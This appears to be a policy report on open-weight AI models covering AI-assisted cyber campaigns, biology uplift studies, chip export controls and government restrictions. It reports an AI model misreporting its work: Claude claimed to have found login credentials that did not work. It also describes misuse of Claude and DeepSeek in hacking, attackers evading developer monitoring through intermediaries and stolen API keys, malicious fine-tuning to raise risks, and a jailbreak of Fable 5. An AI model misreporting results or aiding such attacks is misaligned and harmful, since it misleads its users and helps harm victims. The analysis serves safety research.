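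Anthropic said that it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, closed the accounts it found and warned affected organisations. It also reported that Claude had sometimes claimed to have found login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Claude's trained refusals failed to prevent the campaign, and Anthropic's monitoring caught it only after some of the break-ins. But the company could end the group's access to Claude and warn many victims at once.

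If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic could not have collected its evidence. Each victim could still have detected the attack on its own network, but not the rest of the campaign. A developer that hosts the model can see the whole list of targets, including organisations the attackers have not yet reached. So an open model would have hidden the campaign's plan and extent more than it hid the individual break-ins.

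In September 2025, that secrecy would probably have meant worse results for the attackers, because open models were then well behind on cyber tasks. By October 2026, Vapor Panda was running a campaign with a similar division of labour mainly on DeepSeek. Other groups may have done the same thing earlier unnoticed, so the thirteen-month gap isn't a measure of how long open models took to catch up.

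Monitoring by the developer doesn't catch everything either. The four groups of mid-2026 mostly used Claude, and the public learned of them because they had left their servers open and CrowdStrike could look inside. Anthropic did not comment before WIRED published its article, so it is unclear whether the company had already found them. One group reached Claude through an intermediary service in China, which can make it harder for a developer to identify the user.

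Attackers can also steal access to models. Amazon found that ARTEX agents had spent about a month collecting the keys that companies use to pay for AI services, then used them to pay for more of the same work, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. A group that can do this doesn't need free weights, but it does leave traces with the keys' owners and the companies that run the models. These agents revealed themselves by sending requests, along with records of their operations, to decoy systems that Amazon had set up.

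Most of these discoveries depended on the attackers' mistakes. A careful group that ran a downloaded model and secured its servers would be much less likely to appear in the public record. Counts of known cases therefore probably understate private use of open-weight models compared with use of Claude, though nobody knows by how much.

### Did open weights make the cyberattacks worse?

Two different comparisons are possible:

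harm added by AI = harm with all models available − harm with no models

harm added by open weights = harm with all models available − harm with closed models only

Suppose a group could breach 20 organisations without AI, 90 with closed models only, and 100 with both closed and open-weight models. In this invented example, AI adds 80 breaches, but open weights add only 10. Nearly all the published evidence concerns the overall effect of AI rather than the additional effect of open weights.

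That evidence suggests attacks are happening faster and on a larger scale. The FBI said some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining a high level of access in under three hours, and warned that the program lets people with little expertise run complex attacks. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks led by AI agents in September 2026 and had counted 126 in October when it spoke to CyberScoop. Detections rise partly because investigators look harder, but this increase is large.

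The agents' contribution is limited. Google's researchers had seen no evidence of attacks that ran without human control. The security company Arete, writing about AI-assisted attacks on FortiGate firewalls in *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, concluded that AI can improve efficiency at scale but doesn't replace technical skill. Meyers likewise said the main danger is faster and larger versions of existing attacks, which organisations can still detect if they watch their networks closely.

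It is much harder to show that open weights in particular made a difference. Attackers switch easily between models and often combine them. Deepwatch, another security company, described a suspected Chinese state campaign in which V4-Pro did the reasoning while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carried out the commands. If V4-Pro had not existed, the attackers could probably have used Claude for both, since its safeguards did not stop the four groups that mostly used Claude.

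The FBI's finding that DeepSeek dominates is the strongest evidence that open-weight release has spread dangerous capability. ARTEX users can connect Claude or GPT instead, so those who choose DeepSeek presumably do so for reasons such as lower cost or fewer refusals. Without open-weight models, some of them would have switched to a closed model, and others would have achieved less or been caught sooner. Open-weight models probably help criminals with little money or patience more than they help a state group that can pay for access, steal keys or set up many accounts.

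Open weights have probably made some attacks cheaper and harder to trace, but no published case shows damage that required a downloaded model. This could change if developers of closed models become much better at shutting attackers out, because attackers would then gain more from a model that nobody can withdraw.

### How dangerous could someone make gpt-oss?

In August 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming that an attacker would do the same.

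For biology, they gave the model access to a web browser and used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered models with OpenAI's closed o3 and the best open-weight models of the time.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger protection. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models, but that it did not substantially advance what those models could already do. They say these results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

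Open-weight models scored close to o3, a leading closed model, on at least one test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, and that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. By this measure, open-weight models from three companies had nearly all of o3's relevant written knowledge by the summer of 2025.

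This test was more demanding than most because the researchers tried to make the model dangerous. But OpenAI was judging its own release, and comparing the model with o3 made the result look more reassuring. Two days after gpt-oss came out, the company released GPT-5, which it treated as "High" in biology as a precaution. Small gains in capability over other open models can also add up.

The study is now more than a year old, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. The government evaluations of V4-Pro and K3 discussed earlier don't update its findings, because neither measured whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. GLM-5.2 readily answers sensitive biology questions, which shows that its refusals are weaker but not how useful its answers would be.

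A closed model provides some indirect evidence. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. If open-weight models trail in biology by the general lag of four to eight months, one with similar ability would have appeared between June and October 2026. That is a guess, because a model can trail by more in one subject than in another.

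### What did the laboratory trial find?

Written tests can't show whether a model helps people do practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, randomly divided into two groups. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble work with viruses.

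The main outcome, the share of participants who completed the core series of tasks, was 5.2% with language models and 6.6% without. Those percentages match 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

With so few successes, the trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 9 percentage points worse with language models to 6 points better. The true completion rate could therefore have nearly doubled. The number of people needed in each group to detect a change from p₁ to p₂ is roughly:

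n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor of 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

The individual tasks give more information, because more people completed them. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the range for that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

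The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show whether that is still true in 2026, because participants used only earlier models and people have since become better at using language models. It also tested only novices. Someone with a biology degree might gain more from the same model, because they could carry out its advice and recognise its mistakes. Both groups' results concern language models in general, so even a clear benefit would not have shown how much open weights add.

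### Why cyberattacks and biology need separate answers

Hackers are mainly short of skilled labour, which a language model can supply directly. A harness can run a command as soon as the model writes it and return the result within seconds, so if most attempts fail, the agents can make thousands more. In biology, a person has to carry out the instructions with real materials. A mistake may not become visible for days, and the model has no information about what went wrong unless the person can describe it. The trial suggests that this practical work stopped most novices, whatever help they had.

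Defenders can also respond faster to cyberattacks than to new diseases. A company can repair its software, replace stolen passwords and disconnect a machine within hours, although that can still be too slow when an intrusion takes less than three hours. Responding to a new disease may take months, because people have to develop, make and distribute vaccines or drugs. Deaths also can't be reversed, whereas backed-up data can be restored. However, biology has a physical checkpoint that hacking lacks, because companies that sell DNA can refuse suspicious orders.

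Cyberattacks are easier to study than biological misuse. Attackers have to interact with other people's systems, which leaves records, and researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet by early November. Some espionage still goes unnoticed for a long time. According to TechRadar, the Chinese group Salt Typhoon's campaign against American phone companies had reportedly been running for more than two years when the White House confirmed it in 2024. Someone who asks a private copy of a model about biology does not have to interact with anyone else's system, so investigators might learn of it only after a purchase, a tip-off or an outbreak.

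The lack of public cases is therefore weaker evidence in biology than in hacking. Hundreds of known attacks give some idea of what open-weight models add to hacking, even if the comparison with closed models is uncertain. The 2025 tests show that open models held much of the relevant biological knowledge, but the attacks described above don't show who uses it. It remains unknown whether the models would let someone do harm that was previously out of reach. The potential damage is so large that even a small increase in the chance of success would matter, and the one trial was much too small to rule out such an increase.

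## Do chip export controls still slow DeepSeek and its peers?

US export controls probably still slow DeepSeek by limiting the chips it has for experiments, very large training runs and serving users. They did not prevent V3, which needed only 2,048 chips of a type that the first controls had not banned. By late 2026, China's government was contributing to the shortage by holding back Nvidia chips that the US had agreed to let into the country.

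### What each rule left on sale

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls. Its first rule on AI chips, from October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both, so Nvidia designed the H800, which had slower links. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS stopped considering link speed, which made the H800 illegal to sell to China too.

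| Date | US action | Main Nvidia data-centre chip left for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the A100 and H100 | H800 |
| October 2023 | Restricts the H800 | H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, then allows sales again that summer | H20, with interruptions |
| January 2026 | Considers applications to sell the H200 case by case | H200, in limited numbers |

The H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The H20 is better suited to running models than to training them.

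The 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rule limits sales of a chip to China to half of its sales to customers in the United States, and requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips before export.

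Few H200s had reached mainland China by 14 July, when a Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each. China's planning agency approves every purchase, and Beijing wants companies to use Chinese chips where they can.

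In November, two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in October, which would buy about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Either the sources overstated the stockpile, or most of the sales appear elsewhere in Nvidia's accounts.

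Nvidia has since stopped shipping these chips to China without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Chinese companies can still buy weaker products. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

### What the H800 lost

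Nvidia left the H100's computing power unchanged in the H800 but cut the speed of the links between chips in a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DualPipe and the limit on how many servers each token can reach, both described earlier, helped DeepSeek cope with the slower links. The company also trained V3 without tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits individual calculations across several chips, which must then constantly exchange results.

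Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculated how link speed limits the finished model. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token is a list of about 7,000 numbers and goes to nine experts. Sending a number takes 1 byte and returning the result takes 2, so the time for one exchange is:

3 bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ÷ link speed

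This takes 121 microseconds over an ordinary 50-gigabyte-per-second connection between servers. The chips alternate between two batches, so each of V3's 61 layers needs twice that long. That adds up to at least 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens a second for each user.

Nvidia's later GB200 system connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second, which would raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens a second. Both limits are theoretical, and real systems are slower. But they show that a country cut off from the newest systems loses fast connections between chips as well as computing power.

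### Did V3 show that the controls had failed?

Critics argued in January 2025 that the export controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently, while costing American chipmakers sales.

Chip scarcity shaped some of DeepSeek's engineering, especially how carefully it handled data traffic between chips. But its largest saving came from using few active parameters, which appeals to developers however many chips they have. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. He guessed that the company's reported 50,000 Nvidia chips were a third to a half of what the leading American AI companies had.

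DeepSeek trained V3 about a year after the H800 ban, probably on chips delivered before it. If so, V3 is weak evidence of whether export controls work, because they had not yet left DeepSeek very short of chips.

Amodei's main argument was about the future. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He argued that a company might hide a $1 billion chip purchase but could hardly hide one of $10 billion or $100 billion. If controls kept China from getting millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI. They might then use it to build even better AI and make their lead permanent.

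He also argued that efficiency is no reason to lift the controls, since companies use the savings to train better models. A method that halves the computing a model needs is worth 100,000 extra chips to a company that has 100,000, but only 10,000 to one that has 10,000. Still, because of the access effect described earlier, efficiency weakens controls meant to keep a particular capability out of reach.

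A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked on the forum LessWrong whether Amodei had deliberately played down R1-Zero. The question matters because R1-Zero learned to reason with little extra computing, so a limit on large clusters would not have prevented it. Amodei had partly answered this. He thought reasoning models were at an unusually cheap early stage and that developers would soon spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on this kind of training.

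Amodei predicted that the controls would greatly widen the gap in chips with the next generation of clusters. Evidence from 2026, covered in the next part, supports that prediction. But the chip shortage has not clearly led to a longer lag in capability so far. Open-weight models, including the best ones, which are mostly Chinese, stayed roughly the same number of months behind closed models throughout the year.

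### How short of chips is DeepSeek?

DeepSeek says it cannot serve V4-Pro to as many users as it would like because it is short of high-end computing power. It expects to cut V4-Pro's price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems are available in large numbers, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). This is the best direct evidence of a shortage, though companies also have reasons to blame their suppliers for high prices.

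According to a leaked transcript, Liang told investors in May 2026 that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000, or 8%. He said he expected shortages to last about three years. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine but paused a funding round days after it appeared.

Huawei's total capacity for 2026 is roughly 750,000 chips, shared among all Chinese AI companies, according to the same article. American laboratories run single systems of more than 100,000 chips, most of them faster than Huawei's. ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s, enough for a cluster about the size of those that trained models of the GPT-4 generation. These comparisons are rough, and a proper estimate would need to include every company's chips and how much of the time each chip was in use.

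Prices also suggest that H200s are hard to get in mainland China. CNA reports that sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

The shortage may also have delayed V4. DeepSeek released V3 seven months after V2 but took another 16 months to release a preview of V4. According to reports in August 2025, it had failed to complete a successful training run of R2, a planned successor to R1, on Huawei's chips, despite having Huawei engineers on site. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and never released R2. But it improved V3 several times in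 those 16 months, so the gap doesn't prove that V4 was delayed.

DeepSeek can't buy Nvidia's newest chips because of American controls, but those controls are only part of the reason it can't get more H200s. If 600,000 H200s really are in Hong Kong, they have more than seven times the computing power of the large Huawei cluster that DeepSeek plans to build, and Beijing could ease the shortage by letting them into the mainland. According to CNA, The Information reported in July that Chinese officials had told DeepSeek it could buy a limited number of H200s for training. It is unclear whether the company has received any.

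### Which chips trained V4?

DeepSeek hasn't said which chips it used for V4. Some press reports described V4 as a model for Huawei chips, others as one for Chinese chips in general or for a mix of Chinese and Nvidia chips. The reports often didn't distinguish between training the model and running it.

The V4 technical report mentions Huawei's chips in connection with one method, which divides the experts among chips. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, as eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026) notes. The report gives the method's speed gains for running the model and for generating answers during reinforcement learning, so they don't show which chips DeepSeek used for pre-training.

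Huawei made a stronger claim on the day of the release, saying that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training, according to a Reuters report carried in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Huawei did not say which part, and it did not make the same claim about V4-Pro.

The claims about Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, concern only running V4. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that Cambricon had the model running on its chips through vLLM from the first day. Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Huawei likewise announced immediate support for V4 on its newest chips.

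In July, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) described how a team led by Huawei had further post-trained the V4 models on Ascend chips. This shows only what Huawei's hardware can do with a base model that DeepSeek had already trained.

DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips and used Huawei chips for some of V4-Flash's training and for serving users, though only DeepSeek can confirm this. This account fits the reported trouble with R2. An unnamed source also told the Financial Times that Chinese companies in general still train on Nvidia hardware and increasingly run their models on Chinese chips.

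### The planned Huawei cluster

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The installation would be one of the largest known clusters of Chinese AI chips. Neither company had confirmed the plan when Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* appeared.

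By Huawei's specifications, each chip performs up to 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half as many as an H100. The theoretical peak speed of 160,000 of them would therefore equal that of about 80,000 H100s. The 950DT compares better on memory, which often matters more for running a model than for training one. It has 144 gigabytes of memory and reads 4 terabytes per second, compared with 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200.

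According to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, DeepSeek plans to run its models on the cluster but has no current plans to train them there, although Huawei designed the chip for both uses. The cluster would therefore ease the shortage that limits V4-Pro's service and could free Nvidia chips for training.

Delivery of these Huawei chips may take more than a year. Shortages of advanced memory and other parts could limit Huawei to the low hundreds of thousands of them in 2026, and DeepSeek has to share them with other customers. American controls on chipmaking equipment, which BIS extended in December 2024, are probably one reason Chinese companies can't simply make more.

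Chinese chips can be of some use for training, however. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, said in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 of them. If DeepSeek could train frontier models on Chinese chips, controls on Nvidia chips would matter much less, and Huawei's output would become the main limit.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Some restricted chips do reach China. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, a post by a data-centre company, describes a US smuggling case that became public in December 2025 and involved $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, enough for two clusters like the one that trained V3 but a small fraction of a large American system. CNA's sources said intermediaries had brought in small quantities of H200s. Sellers in China were also offering servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which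 Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell there, for more than 20 million yuan each.

Whether DeepSeek itself has used smuggled chips is unclear. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's stock included about 10,000 H100s. Amodei pointed out that if DeepSeek had any H100s, someone must have smuggled them, because the controls had covered that chip since its release. But the estimate is unverified, and Nvidia described DeepSeek's work as "fully export control compliant".

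Chinese companies have also been able to avoid the controls legally by renting chips in other countries. BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export because the customer receives no hardware, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A BIS rule released on 16 November 2026 largely closes this route. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass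 the chips on.

V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s had about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the limit. With 750 chips, which would have been within the limit, the same run would have taken about five months instead of two. R1's final runs used 512 chips and would have needed no licence. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might stay below it by renting chips at several unconnected sites, which would work for small experiments but not for one large training run.

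The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress.

### What chip controls can and cannot limit

Controls work best against projects that need a very large number of chips at once. A training run that occupies 100,000 chips for three months would take 10,000 similar chips two and a half years, by which time the model would be out of date. Controls also limit experiments, because a laboratory with a tenth of the chips can test only about a tenth as many ideas at a given model size, or has to test them on smaller models, where some of the most valuable methods show little benefit. They also limit how many users a laboratory can serve, since every question takes up chip time.

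Export controls can do very little to prevent a small final training run. At the speed of V3's chips, the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received could repeat V3's entire training in about 12 days and pre-train a model of V4-Pro's size in about a month. To prevent runs of that size, the United States would have to limit China to a few thousand chips, and China passed that number years ago.

Chip controls also cannot recall weights that DeepSeek has already published. Anyone outside China can run V4-Pro on a rented server, and inside China the model runs on Huawei's and Cambricon's chips as well as Nvidia's. A chip shortage in China limits how many copies can run there at once. It could also delay the next model and the release of its weights.

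## Can governments restrict models that are cheap to train or free to download?

A government can stop a developer under its jurisdiction from publishing a model's weights. It can also make published weights harder for law-abiding companies to use, but it can't recall them. As training becomes more efficient, laws that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute don't cover increasingly capable models. Because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, the Chinese government has more power over new releases than the US government does.

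### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

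The Act exempts open-source models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP from some duties, according to Longterm Wiki's *Open vs Closed Source AI*. Their developers don't have to supply technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, open and closed models have the same duties.

California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which first appeared in a 2023 executive order by President Biden, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. The law requires developers above the threshold to publish information about their models' risks and report safety incidents, but doesn't forbid them to publish weights.

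| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 97% | 10% |
| GPT-4 (outside estimate) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 200% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 380% | 38% |

V4-Pro is too close to the EU threshold to tell from the estimate whether it exceeds it. The estimate covers only pre-training, while the Act counts all the computation that goes into a model before release. If post-training added 5%, roughly R1's share of V3's GPU-hours, the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. The model is far below California's threshold by any method. So is every other Chinese model released by 20 October 2026, since the largest took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites.

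### Why capable models fall below a fixed line

A training-compute threshold can quickly become outdated. GPT-4 was well above the EU's threshold in 2023, but 21 months later DeepSeek released V3, a better model that was well below it. V4-Pro, which is at about the threshold, performed as well as GPT-5 in the US government's tests.

The formula given earlier for how soon a follower catches up can also estimate when the compute needed for a capability will fall below a regulatory threshold. If that compute falls 3-fold a year, a capability that first took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP will need less than California's threshold after a year and less than the EU's after about three. If it falls 10-fold a year, it will pass California's threshold in less than six months and the EU's in about 18 months.

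Distillation lets developers train capable models below regulatory compute thresholds sooner. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to teach a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason. Even at 10,000 tokens per example, one pass through them would take only about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/6,500 of the EU threshold, not counting the computation already spent on the Qwen model.

Users can also get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which doesn't change its training compute at all.

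Meanwhile, leading developers keep increasing their training compute, so more of their models exceed a fixed threshold each year. Such a threshold therefore identifies the largest developers reasonably well, but it is a poor way to find every model with a particular dangerous ability.

### Thresholds on capability or on the developer

Lawmakers could instead base duties on what a model can do. Özcan and colleagues propose several levels of openness, where each model's level depends on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Capability-based rules would cover a small model with dangerous abilities but exempt a large, harmless one.

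However, capability is much harder to measure than compute. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a commentary in The Wire China, warns that without reliable measurements, officials may misjudge a model that then spreads around the world. Developers of open-weight models can still finish testing before they publish anything, so late testing matters less for these models.

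Governments could also base duties on a developer's size. SB 53 does this in part, by placing extra duties on developers that exceed the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to check, but a well-funded laboratory that concentrates on research, as DeepSeek once did, may have very little revenue. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company sooner, if it reported its spending honestly.

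Governments can combine these measures by using each where it works better, with compute and spending determining which developers must run tests and the test results determining what they may publish. This combination would still miss a small developer that distils a dangerous model cheaply.

### How the US government shut off a closed model

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can stop access to a closed model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June as a public version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with added safeguards against hacking. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it.

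On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and to foreigners inside the United States, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Because it could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, it disabled both models for all customers that night. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

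The letter relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in Mondaq (2026):

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Existing export regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

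An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Its use here was open to challenge because three government advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, did not treat remote access to software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department may have lacked it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export would be the weights, the computation or the capability itself. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

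Anthropic also disputed the reason for the order. It said the bypass had found only minor flaws that other public models could find too, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

The government then retreated in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that neither side explained what had changed in Fable 5. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 18-day restriction made the model any safer.

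### Why the same order would not work on published weights

The directive worked because a single American company, Anthropic, controlled access to Fable 5 and could disable it within hours. Users had never had copies of the weights, so they could not keep running the model themselves.

A similar letter about V4-Pro would have no comparable effect. DeepSeek is in China, where American officials can't prosecute it. Even if the company agreed to close its own service, existing copies would keep working.

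Washington would also have had difficulty restricting a published American model. US export regulations generally don't control technology that is already public and can be passed on without restriction. Cheung and Wang say in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights.

The Biden administration had deliberately preserved this exception. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it excluded all published weights. According to *The open weight paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, the agency judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing such weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks".

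The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have exempted more of them. It made sense not to restrict capability that was already public, but the exemption made American controls depend on the decisions of foreign developers.

The rule never took full effect and does not restrict anyone today. ChinaTalk reports that the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, while Mayer Brown describes the move as a policy of not enforcing it.

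### China's draft export controls

China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 to discuss export controls on both closed and open models. According to the Washington research institute FDD (2026), the proposals included simple licences for less capable models, closer monitoring of stronger ones and tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models without permission. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to a Reuters report cited by The Wire China.

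On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them related to AI. An advanced model would need an export licence if it met any one of three criteria:

- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

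Press reports differ on whether these conditions must be met together. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a model trained on "important data" that also meets a size or ranking test. But KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the draft would prohibit exports of models trained on sensitive national data and separately restrict very large or world-leading ones. ChinaTalk, which examined the draft in detail, also treats the three thresholds as alternatives, and this reading is probably correct.

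The compute threshold would not have applied to any Chinese model at the time. The parameter threshold would have applied to four, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The parameter threshold is better suited to Chinese developers' mixture-of-experts models, which are large relative to the computation they need. However, a developer could stay below it by making a model slightly smaller.

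V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and falls below both numerical thresholds. The ranking test is much broader. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and a model could qualify on usage alone, so one of DeepSeek's cheap and popular Flash models might need a licence even though stronger models exist.

The effect on open weights depends on how officials handle new releases. The draft doesn't cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or technology that is already public. The Commerce Ministry promised to clear new open-source models as soon as a company applies. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). He also warned that the rules could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud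 companies, since running a covered model on their servers would count as an export.

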